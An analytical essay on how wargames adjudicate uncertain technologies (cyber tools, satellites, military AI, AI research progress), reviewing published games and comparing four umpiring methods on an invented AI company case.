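A loss table works if the next battle resembles the last ones. A missile fired at a tank will probably stop it from moving, but sometimes destroys it or misses. The handbook contrasts this with an attempt to coerce a politician, who may give in or refuse, but may also expose the operation and leave the attacker worse off. The size of a cyber attack's effect is also hard to predict. An attacking division will probably beat a brigade but not another division, while one person with a cyber tool might leave a whole brigade unable to do its job.

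Secrecy keeps designers of cyber wargames from collecting better data. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that knowledge about cyber weapons is so divided among groups that the games' scenarios and data suffer. Someone who knows how well a weapon works may not be allowed to tell the designer. *Wargaming Cybersecurity* (2018), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, also describes secrecy as a limit on these games.

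Many cyber tools depend on a flaw that the defender can repair after discovering the attack. A tool that worked in 80% of attacks last year may therefore work in none this year. Artillery shells don't have this problem, because the enemy can't make them harmless by studying one.

The record also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. War on the Rocks points out that cyberattacks are often invisible. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed, and defenders notice 10 of those successes and 30 of the 60 failures. A table built from the attacks they noticed would show a success rate of 25% instead of 40%.

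AI research has most of the same problems. A company discovers a particular training method only once, under conditions that won't recur, and it may keep its failures and successes secret.

### Judges, dice and public opinion

One response is to give human judges a formal procedure. The US Marine Corps asked RAND to develop a wargame for its Information Warfighter Exercise, which trains people to plan operations such as deception and messaging. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Connable and colleagues, 2021) contains the rules from the 2020 exercises. Two opposing teams plan their information activities, add details and change the plans as events unfold, then turn parts of them into specific actions. Each team argues for its own actions and against its opponent's, and a panel of expert judges uses a structured process and dice to decide whether each action succeeds.

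A second edition by Paul, Welch and colleagues (2024) includes rules for larger operations and for competition short of war. Because arguments affect the judges, a team with a good plan may do badly if it explains the plan poorly. That suits a training exercise, since real planners have to persuade commanders. In an analytical game, it would be hard to tell whether a team won because of its plan or its explanation.

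The British handbook describes a more rule-bound method for public opinion. A marker on a track shows support for a government, from very low to very high. In the middle of the track, an influence action has an 80% chance of moving the marker. At either end, the chance is 30%, because people with extreme views are harder to persuade. Shifting a moderate audience would take an average of 1.25 attempts, and shifting an extreme one would take 3.3.

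A public support track matters only if it changes what players do. In a Falklands wargame for the Royal Marines, losing ships reduces support at home. When support falls far enough, the players receive a political order to regain the initiative, which leads them to attack Goose Green. An AI game could track public support for AI in the same way. Serious accidents would lower it until a government player had to act, though the designer would still have to guess how likely those accidents are.

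### A cyber operation in stages

A cyber operation involves getting into a system, doing something there, staying hidden and keeping the tool for later use. Resolving the operation with a single roll combines all of these. *CyberWar: 2025*, an educational game from the US Naval Postgraduate School, separates most of them. *Interactive Wargaming CyberWar* (Long and Mulch, 2017) describes how up to six players compete for servers on a map. Each server gives its owner one point per turn to spend on attacks, defenses and research.

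Research involves no chance, but players face uncertainty when they use the actions they have developed. A player starts with basic actions for defense, attack and exploitation (secretly entering another network). Four points unlock a better action in one of these areas, and four more unlock the best.

Each server has a security level from 1 to 4, which counts in both attack and defense. In the designers' example, a level-4 server attacks a level-3 server and succeeds if a 100-sided die shows 43 or higher, a 58% chance. The example fits this formula:

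target = 100 × defender's level / (attacker's level + defender's level)

The weakest attacker therefore still has a 21% chance against the strongest defender, and the strongest attacker has an 81% chance against the weakest. An attack on that level-3 server could go as follows:

1. **Look.** The attacker scans the server to learn its level and connections.
2. **Enter.** A successful exploit gives the attacker hidden access. The attacker earns a point from the server each turn, even though its owner still controls it and receives no warning.
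3. **Weaken.** A successful implant reduces the server to level 1 for that turn. The game resolves implants before attempts to seize a server, so the attacker's chance of seizing it rises from 58% to 81%.
4. **Act.** The attacker can seize the server openly, blame another player for the attack, or destroy the server for everyone.
5. **Search.** The owner finds the intruder only by spending points to scan the server or analyze the whole network. Removing the intruder takes a separate action that the owner must have researched.

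The last step is useful for AI games because a company may know a spy is in its network but be unable to remove them.

Players who unlock an action in *CyberWar: 2025* can use it for the rest of the game, so the rules don't account for cyber tools that stop working after they are used. A designer could add a die roll after each use, with a 30% chance that the tool is exposed and becomes worthless. The tool would then survive three uses 34% of the time, so a government that used it for three minor thefts would probably not have it in a crisis.

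The target might also repair the flaw without knowing that anyone had a tool to exploit it. Suppose the umpire secretly rolls for this each turn, with a 10% chance of repair. After four turns, an unused tool has a 66% chance of still working, but its owner can't be sure without trying it. Players then have to weigh the risk of using a tool too early against the risk of saving it until it no longer works.

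#### How long an intruder stays hidden

In *CyberWar: 2025*, an intruder can stay indefinitely if the owner never spends resources looking for it. In CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), by contrast, intrusions end very quickly unless attackers are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them. The difference comes largely from how often the defender checks. If a defender has a 10% chance of finding an intruder each week, the intruder has only a 25% chance of lasting 13 weeks. If the game instead rolls that 10% once per three-month turn, the intruder has a 90% chance of lasting the same period.

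The CNA model also suggests that a defender should improve existing detection tools before buying another of the same quality, because each additional one helps much less. In a game, each new monitoring system an AI company buys should therefore add less protection than the one before.

Hidden operations also make more work for the umpire. *Cyber Maneuver, Operations, and Combat* (Dodson and Bradley, 2022) describes a game that gives each side limited information. Units and networks have capability values that help the umpire decide results, and a one-hour turn represents a week. In the tabletop version of *CyberWar: 2025*, each round took up to ten minutes because the organizers had to collect secret orders, resolve them together and return separate results to each player. Most mistakes occurred when several players attacked one server. Long and Mulch moved the game to a computer partly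 for this reason. An AI game with secret research and several spies could benefit from the same change, even if a person still decides whether the research succeeds.

### Attacks in space

AFWI, the US Air Force's wargaming institute, lists Schriever Wargame 23, part of a series about conflict in space. A designer can make a simple space module by adapting the cyber stages slightly for satellites.

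A satellite's orbit affects how long a jammer can reach it. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within range of a particular ground station only briefly. One in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, so a jammer within range can interfere with it continuously. In a game with long turns, the umpire doesn't need to track each pass and could rule that a jammer blocks a geostationary satellite's service for the whole turn but only reduces the service from satellites in low orbit.

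A jammed satellite should return to normal when the jamming stops, but destroying a satellite is permanent and can leave debris that threatens others. The most destructive attack in *CyberWar: 2025* has a similar drawback, because it removes a server that the attacker could otherwise have captured. Long and Mulch found that a lucky player could gain too much from it, and suggested making such attacks harder or letting players rebuild.

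To model debris, suppose every destroyed satellite adds a 2% chance per turn of losing each remaining satellite in that orbit. After three are destroyed, a country with 50 satellites there loses three per turn on average, while one with 10 loses 0.6. A country with few satellites might accept that exchange, so a designer who wants players to hesitate before destroying satellites needs another deterrent, such as diplomatic retaliation.

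The umpire should also report the loss of a satellite separately from who caused it. Many sensors can detect a missile launch, but jamming or a software attack may look like a malfunction. After jamming or a software attack, the umpire could tell the owner only that the satellite has stopped responding, and require the owner to use an action to investigate. If players learn the attacker's identity automatically, they never have to decide whether to retaliate on weak evidence.

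### Weapons that exist only on cards

Designers can ask what a new weapon would change if it worked, which avoids having to estimate whether it will. NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game uses cards that describe ideas for future systems. HCSS's *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* (2011) announced a session in which technicians, analysts and officers from eight countries would judge such ideas in four scenarios. *Concept Development Assessment Games* describes a related format in which two opposing teams plan with concept cards, then confront each other in a discussion.

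In Canada's version, participants invent the weapons. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1 Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-day session with 24 scientists and military participants. Two teams made up mostly of scientists invented systems for five situations, including a hostage rescue and an attack on military command systems. A team of officers then tried to defeat these systems. The scientists' teams produced 18 of the session's 47 cards, the officers' team 13 and individuals 16.

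Confronting the officers exposed weaknesses in the cards. But the teams could focus too much on winning, so Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues proposed adding a joint session in which both sides would strengthen the ideas.

The second part of the Canadian method tests the cards with different tasks. Teams of officers first plan a mission without the new systems, then receive the cards and revise their plans. The more a card changes a plan, the more disruptive the system is.

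This also works for AI. Suppose government players have planned to inspect every large data center. The umpire gives them a card for a training method that works on thousands of small, scattered computers. If they abandon the inspections, the card has shown that their plan assumed training would need large data centers, and the umpire didn't have to estimate the odds of inventing the method.

However, a card can ruin a plan even if nobody could ever build the system it describes, so ranking systems by disruption alone would favor impossible ones. An analyst setting research priorities also needs a separate forecast of whether and when each system could exist. A system with a 20% chance of arriving within five years may deserve more attention than a more disruptive one with a 1% chance.

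### Military AI in the REAIM game

The wargame for the REAIM summit on responsible military AI covers both inventing AI systems and using them. *REAIM War Game*, by de Nooijer and Stolk, describes three turns that each cover about 6 to 12 months, with jumps of several years between them. Players act as fictional states, companies, insurgents, criminals and aid organizations. Each AI function, such as sensing or targeting, has three levels. Only states and companies can research these levels, and they must have one level before they can develop the next.

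A research project has a 40% to 80% chance of success. The chance rises by 10 percentage points for each other faction that already has the capability, and by another 10 if factions work together, up to the 80% maximum. If a project starts at 40%, two rivals have the capability and a partner joins, the chance is 70%.

No faction can research level II before the second turn or level III before the third, and none can skip a level, however good its idea is. A faction that starts with level I and makes one attempt per turn therefore has a 16% to 64% chance of reaching level III by the end. A faction whose projects keep succeeding can hold level III while an unlucky rival is still at level I.

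The rules for using AI leave much more to judgment. Each card describes what an AI can do but gives no success rate. One card covers adding false data to an enemy's training set to weaken the resulting AI. Players who use a capability argue why it should help, and other players respond. A facilitator then sets the chance of success in steps of 10 percentage points, and a 10-sided die decides the result.

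Suppose a facilitator gives an AI-guided drone attack a 70% chance of success. A roll of 4 or lower, a 40% chance, destroys the defender, a 7 leaves both sides locked in combat, and a 10 destroys the attacker. Other rolls push one side back or take it out of combat for the turn. A 10 also leads to a second roll, with a 50% chance of an extra mishap such as a fatal AI error, so these mishaps happen in 5% of attempts, whether the AI is simple or advanced.

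A research project either produces the AI on the card or produces nothing, so no faction unknowingly develops a defective system. A strategy game about AI safety would need to make that possible, perhaps through a hidden roll that the umpire reveals only when the system fails.

Players keep their units' AI cards face down until they use them. Using a capability reveals it to rivals, so players have a reason to hold back their best AI. Facilitators run three areas of the game in parallel, so two of them could give the same AI different odds. That may not matter much for teaching players about military AI, which is the game's purpose, but anyone who wanted to compare weapons would first need to make the rulings consistent.

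### One run or many

Playing a game many times lets a designer change one assumption and keep the rest. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) did this with 580 players in 115 teams. All teams faced the same crisis, but they differed in whether their own nuclear systems had a cyber weakness and whether they had a tool to exploit one in their opponent's. Fear of a weakness didn't push teams toward an immediate nuclear strike. The greater danger came from teams that had a tool, became overconfident and chose more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

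This finding is about what people do when they believe they have such a tool, so it doesn't depend on how often the tool would really work. An AI game could use the same design by telling only some government teams that their country's AI can disable a rival's data centers. If those teams act more aggressively than the others, the belief is dangerous even if the AI would have failed.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a single exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from NATO countries. The game's five turns covered about a day of a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. The AI applied steady pressure but never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia considered it more measured than the real Russian government.

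Wolfe traces this caution partly to the prompt, which penalized choices that risked escalation, and partly to the tendency of AI models trained on a broad collection of texts to give rational, consensus-style answers. Wolfe used the exercise to test the AI as an opponent and did not conclude from it that Russia would avoid nuclear threats. A planner who did might be mistaking an effect of the prompt for evidence about Russia. Repeating the game several times with a weaker penalty or none would show how much of the caution came from that instruction.

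Caffrey (2013) warns in *Wargaming for Defense Practitioners* that even many runs of a wargame seldom match the range of outcomes possible in reality. If every version of a game assumes that cyber tools work at least half the time, a hundred runs will still leave out a war in which the tools mostly fail. The designer needs to vary the assumption across the whole plausible range, including values that make the new weapon useless.

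### Do these games test weapons or assume them?

Critics object that games about new weapons assume the performance they seem to test. Lawrence (2019), in *Throwing the Dice*, quotes an article about a wargame on the Baltic states that makes this complaint about computer simulations, whose assumptions "become invisible to players and to the policymakers". A 2025 course from MORS (2025), a society for military operations research, has a session titled "Why Cyber Games are Wrong."

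Long and Mulch made secretly exploiting networks the dominant strategy in *CyberWar: 2025* because they wanted to show that it deserves a larger place in military doctrine. Hidden intruders earn points, and their victims must spend resources to find them. In early tests, players who relied on exploitation mostly did well, and Long and Mulch saw this as support for their argument. But they had written the rules that rewarded exploitation, and they kept no detailed record of the tests. The result shows that players could discover the strategy, which is useful in a teaching game, but it is almost no evidence about real cyber operations.

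Institutional interests can add to the problem. War on the Rocks describes people who use large military games to "validate" their pet projects, citing Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, the retired general who commanded the opposing side, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers put the ships back into play and restricted what Van Riper could do, in part because the exercise had other training to complete. As a result, the American side's later success could not show that the new ways of fighting worked against an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

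Defenders of wargames reply that performance is often the wrong thing to ask about. War on the Rocks notes that nobody can observe a threat deterring an attack, because the only sign is that nothing happens. A game lets researchers watch people decide whether to attack. In *Games to support disruptive technology adoption*, de Rosa and Strode use a game to record what players believe about unmanned ships and how much they trust them. The Project on Nuclear Gaming uses experimental games to study how different weapons affect deterrence, but explicitly doesn't assess any particular national policy.

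Games can also reveal requirements. The Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes exercises in which one team plans a realistic mission while another looks for ways to stop it with cyberattacks. The participants identify possible vulnerabilities in the system and how each would affect the mission. Engineers can then test whether a suspected flaw exists, rather than treating the game's odds as a measurement.

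Both sides are right about different conclusions. A game that assumes a cyber tool's success rate can't support the claim that the tool will defeat the enemy, because that depends on how well the tool works. The game can support the claim that a plan fails if the enemy can enter a particular network, since this depends only on whether the enemy could plausibly get in.

An analyst can check whether a game's conclusion depends on the assumed performance of a technology by changing that assumption and asking the players to decide again. Suppose a government in an AI game orders companies to disconnect their most valuable models from the internet because a rival's AI has a 58% chance of breaking in. If the players give the same order when the chance is 21%, the analyst can report the decision without knowing the AI's true ability. If they cancel the order, the government needs a better measurement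 of the rival's AI before it can rely on the game's result.

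## One research program resolved by four methods

An analyst can also apply several adjudication methods to the same case to see where they agree, a practice Epstein traces to Britain's *Influence Wargaming Handbook*. The example below applies four methods to one AI company. The company, events and rulings are all invented.

### The case and the methods

The company has six research units and 100 units of compute, with half the compute for research and half for serving customers. Its AI can do half of its research work, and the player wants to raise that share to 75%, which takes two levels on a research track. Each level represents six months of research by people working without AI, and each turn lasts three months.

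| Turn | What happens | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research | 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3 |
| 2 | At the start of the turn, a strike destroys 80 units of compute | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | The player claims a training method that needs a tenth of the compute | 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4 |

New chips take two turns to arrive, so none ordered after the strike can help. Every method uses the same dice, starting from the left and taking as many as it needs, so differences between the results don't come from luck.

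**Technology tree with a dice pool.** The company rolls one die for each research unit, regardless of how much compute it has, and completes a level if at least one die shows a 5 or 6.

**Investment-to-probability table with a compute input.** The umpire looks up the company's compute in the table below, which assumes that research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions.

| Compute, with six research units | Dice | Chance of completing a level |
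|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 91% |
| 80 | 5 | 87% |
| 60 | 4 | 80% |
| 40 | 2 | 56% |
| 20 | 1 | 33% |

**Free umpire.** The umpire decides everything by judgment and rolls no dice.

**Semi-rigid umpire with a takeoff model.** The umpire starts from this formula:

months of progress = 3 × research multiplier × share of original compute in use

The multiplier is 2 when AI can do half the research and 4 when it can do 75%. The umpire may raise or lower the result by up to half, but must write down why. The formula doesn't use r, the returns to research effort, because people still do much of the company's research.

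Published games already combine rules with judgment. The first structured version of Intelligence Rising used both dice and facilitator's rulings, and Avin and colleagues call it "semi-structured". In the session where China attacked Alphabet, the game master turned the damage into lost talent, which left the company with fewer dice. The Marine Corps wargame by Paul and colleagues also combines expert judgment with dice.

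Neither game starts from a takeoff model. The published exercise that comes closest to doing so is the AI Futures Project's, in which Adler played an AI whose abilities followed a forecast.

### Turn one: ordinary progress

| Method | Inputs and reasoning | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Six dice, a 91% chance; a 5 and a 6 succeed | Level 1 |
| Table | 100 units of compute give six dice and a 91% chance; a 5 and a 6 succeed | Level 1 |
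| Free umpire | AI agents write code for experiments well, but people still choose the experiments and can't read all the results | Level 1, with a backlog of unread results |
| Semi-rigid umpire | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 months | Level 1 |

The four methods give the same level, so a designer who tests them only on an ordinary turn will find little reason to prefer one. Only the free umpire's ruling includes the backlog, which matters later.

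The methods would differ more on a capability jump. The tree and the table allow only one level a turn, while a free umpire can grant a jump at any time. In the takeoff model, a jump follows from earlier progress. Without the strike, the company would reach its goal at the end of turn two, and its multiplier would rise to 4. It would make 12 months of progress in turn three, enough to gain two levels instead of one.

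Two umpires with the same table or formula would give identical rulings here, but both could be wrong. The multiplier of 2 assumes that AI can't make up for the research tasks that still need people. Under the more generous assumption in the earlier table of multipliers, the multiplier would be 5.9, so the company would make almost 18 months of progress in turn one and pass its goal before the strike. A second free umpire might also grant level 1, but could just as reasonably rule that the backlog had delayed it.

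The tree and the table each take about a minute. The free umpire needs two or three minutes to think and explain, and the semi-rigid umpire needs about the same if the formula is already in a spreadsheet. These times are rough estimates for an experienced umpire.

### Turn two: losing 80% of the compute

| Method | Inputs and reasoning | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Six dice, a 91% chance; a 5 and a 6 succeed | Level 2, so AI can do 75% of the research |
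| Table | 20 units of compute give one die and a 33% chance; the die shows 2 | No progress |
| Free umpire | Researchers can run few experiments, so they restore lost data and read the backlog | No new level, but they learn that many training examples taught the models little |
| Semi-rigid umpire | 3 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 months, raised by half because researchers can still analyze finished experiments | 1.8 months, for a total of 7.8 out of 12 |

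The tree produces an absurd result in which the company reaches its goal in the same turn that it loses most of its chips, because no rule connects the two. An umpire could copy the Intelligence Rising ruling and convert the damage into lost talent. If the strike removed four research units, the company would roll only a 2 and a 4, and fail. But those researchers would still be missing when new chips arrived, even though the strike never harmed them.

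The table accounts for the loss, but its result depends on whether researchers can partly make up for missing chips, which is disputed. If they can, the substitution rule gives the company three dice and a 70% chance of reaching level 2. The third die is a 5, so the company reaches it. An analyst who used only one version of the table could therefore report either that the strike stopped automated research or that it didn't, depending on the version, even with the same move and dice.

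The table also treats all 20 surviving units as available for normal use. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer who had played The Endgame proposes that companies always need a small amount of compute for upkeep and much more to train new models. Under that rule, the company would have to use some of the surviving units to keep its existing models running before it could start any experiments.

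The free umpire can consider things that none of the formulas include, such as whether the company had backups, but the size of the loss hardly affects the ruling. If the strike had destroyed 60 units instead of 80, the umpire would probably have ruled the same way, while the table would have raised the chance of success from 33% to 56%.

The company's player is also more likely to dispute a ruling this damaging. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. An umpire using the table can point to the row for 20 units, while a free umpire has to explain the reasoning, which might take five minutes.

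Two free umpires could easily disagree about whether the backlog is enough to finish level 2 this turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed in a similar way when judging how safe an advanced AI system was. Some of their games had more than one facilitator. A designer with two facilitators could ask each to rule privately on a move this important, then compare the answers before announcing a result.

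The semi-rigid umpires have less room to disagree because the limit on adjustments keeps the turn's progress between 0.6 and 1.8 months. The company remains well short of its goal whichever umpire rules. The same limit would be a problem if the formula were badly wrong, because an umpire who was sure that the researchers could do useful work without chips still couldn't give them more than 1.8 months.

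### Turn three: a method outside the rules

The player announces, "Our new method trains the same model with a tenth of the compute." Three research units and half of the remaining research compute go to the method, and the rest stay on the research track.

**The tree** has no node for training methods, and Intelligence Rising doesn't let teams leave talent idle, so the umpire returns the three units to the research track. The company rolls six dice, gets a 5 and a 6, and reaches level 3. Accepting the claim would have no effect, because compute doesn't matter in this version of the game. The ruling takes a minute, and any umpire who follows the rules would make it.

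**The table.** The claim could matter here because compute is an input, but the rules don't say how to decide whether the method works, so a strict umpire ignores the claim. The company still has 20 units of compute. It rolls one die, gets a 3, and makes no progress. Keeping the other three research units on the track wouldn't have helped, because chips are the limit.

Two umpires who both accept the player's whole claim could still give opposite rulings if they disagree about which chips the method saves. If it makes every chip ten times as useful, the company has the equivalent of 200 units and rolls all six dice. Its chance rises from 33% to 91%, and it reaches level 2. But the player claimed only a better way to train models. If final training runs take 5% of the company's compute, as in the earlier example based on OpenAI, they use 1 of the 20 remaining units. The method then frees 0.9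 units, and the company still rolls one die.

**The free umpire.** The umpire asks how the method works. The player replies that the backlog showed which training examples were useless, so the company has removed them. This fits the ruling from turn two, and the umpire finds it convincing. But the company has tried the method only on small models, and larger ones may need some of the removed examples. The umpire rules that the next training run needs a third of the usual compute and that the company stays at level 1.

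This ruling depends on the umpire remembering the backlog. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyzed, so a busy umpire may not write everything down. Another free umpire who had forgotten the backlog might reject the claim, and one who found the explanation brilliant might grant the full tenfold saving.

**The semi-rigid umpire.** This umpire follows the earlier steps for vetting a breakthrough claim. Each of the three research units rolls one die, and each success counts as one turn of ordinary progress. The shortage of chips doesn't reduce the number of dice, because the first tests use small models. If all three dice succeed, the umpire rolls three more. A tenfold saving equals about five turns of ordinary progress, so the company has about a 1% chance of achieving it.

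The dice show 3, 5 and 1. With one success, the next training run needs 63% of the usual compute. The research track has only half the remaining research compute and gains 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 months, for a total of 8.4 out of 12.

A second semi-rigid umpire might find the explanation convincing and add a die. The fourth die is a 6, so the method would need only 40% of the usual compute. The two umpires would give different results but agree that the method works and that the company falls well short of its claim.

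The semi-rigid ruling takes about ten minutes, a third of a half-hour round in Intelligence Rising. The free umpire might need five minutes. A game that starts from a forecast can still be long. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had played both games recalled that the AI Futures exercise took more than six hours and The Endgame took an hour and a half. Adjudication is only one possible reason for the difference.

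### Four different companies

After three turns, the company is at level 3 under the tree and level 1 under the table. It is also at level 1 under the free umpire, but with much cheaper training. Under the semi-rigid umpire, it is 40% of the way from level 1 to level 2, with slightly cheaper training. A government player would have good reason to fear the company at level 3 and could probably wait before acting against it in the other three cases.

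In Epstein's test, replacing one AI judge with another changed 7.7% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5% under the free method. If those rates applied independently to each of the three turns here, two semi-rigid umpires would agree on every turn roughly 79% of the time, and two free umpires roughly 56%. Real agreement would probably be lower, because Epstein counted only whether an action succeeded, while these umpires also decide how large an advance is.

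| Method | Capability jump | Limits on compute | Breakthrough claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with a dice pool | Fails: one level a turn at most | Fails: the strike has no effect | Fails: the method has no node and saves nothing that the game counts |
| Table with a compute input | Fails: one level a turn at most | Partly passes: lost chips lower the odds, but players need a separate record to avoid using chips twice | Fails: an umpire must decide whether the method works and which chips it saves |
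| Free umpire | Partly passes: any jump is possible, but nothing determines how often | Partly passes: the ruling reflects the loss but not its exact size | Passes, but another umpire may rule very differently |
| Semi-rigid umpire with a takeoff model | Passes if the model is reasonable: progress triggers the jump | Passes: both the strike and the split between projects slow research | Passes, with stated odds and partial success, but takes the longest |
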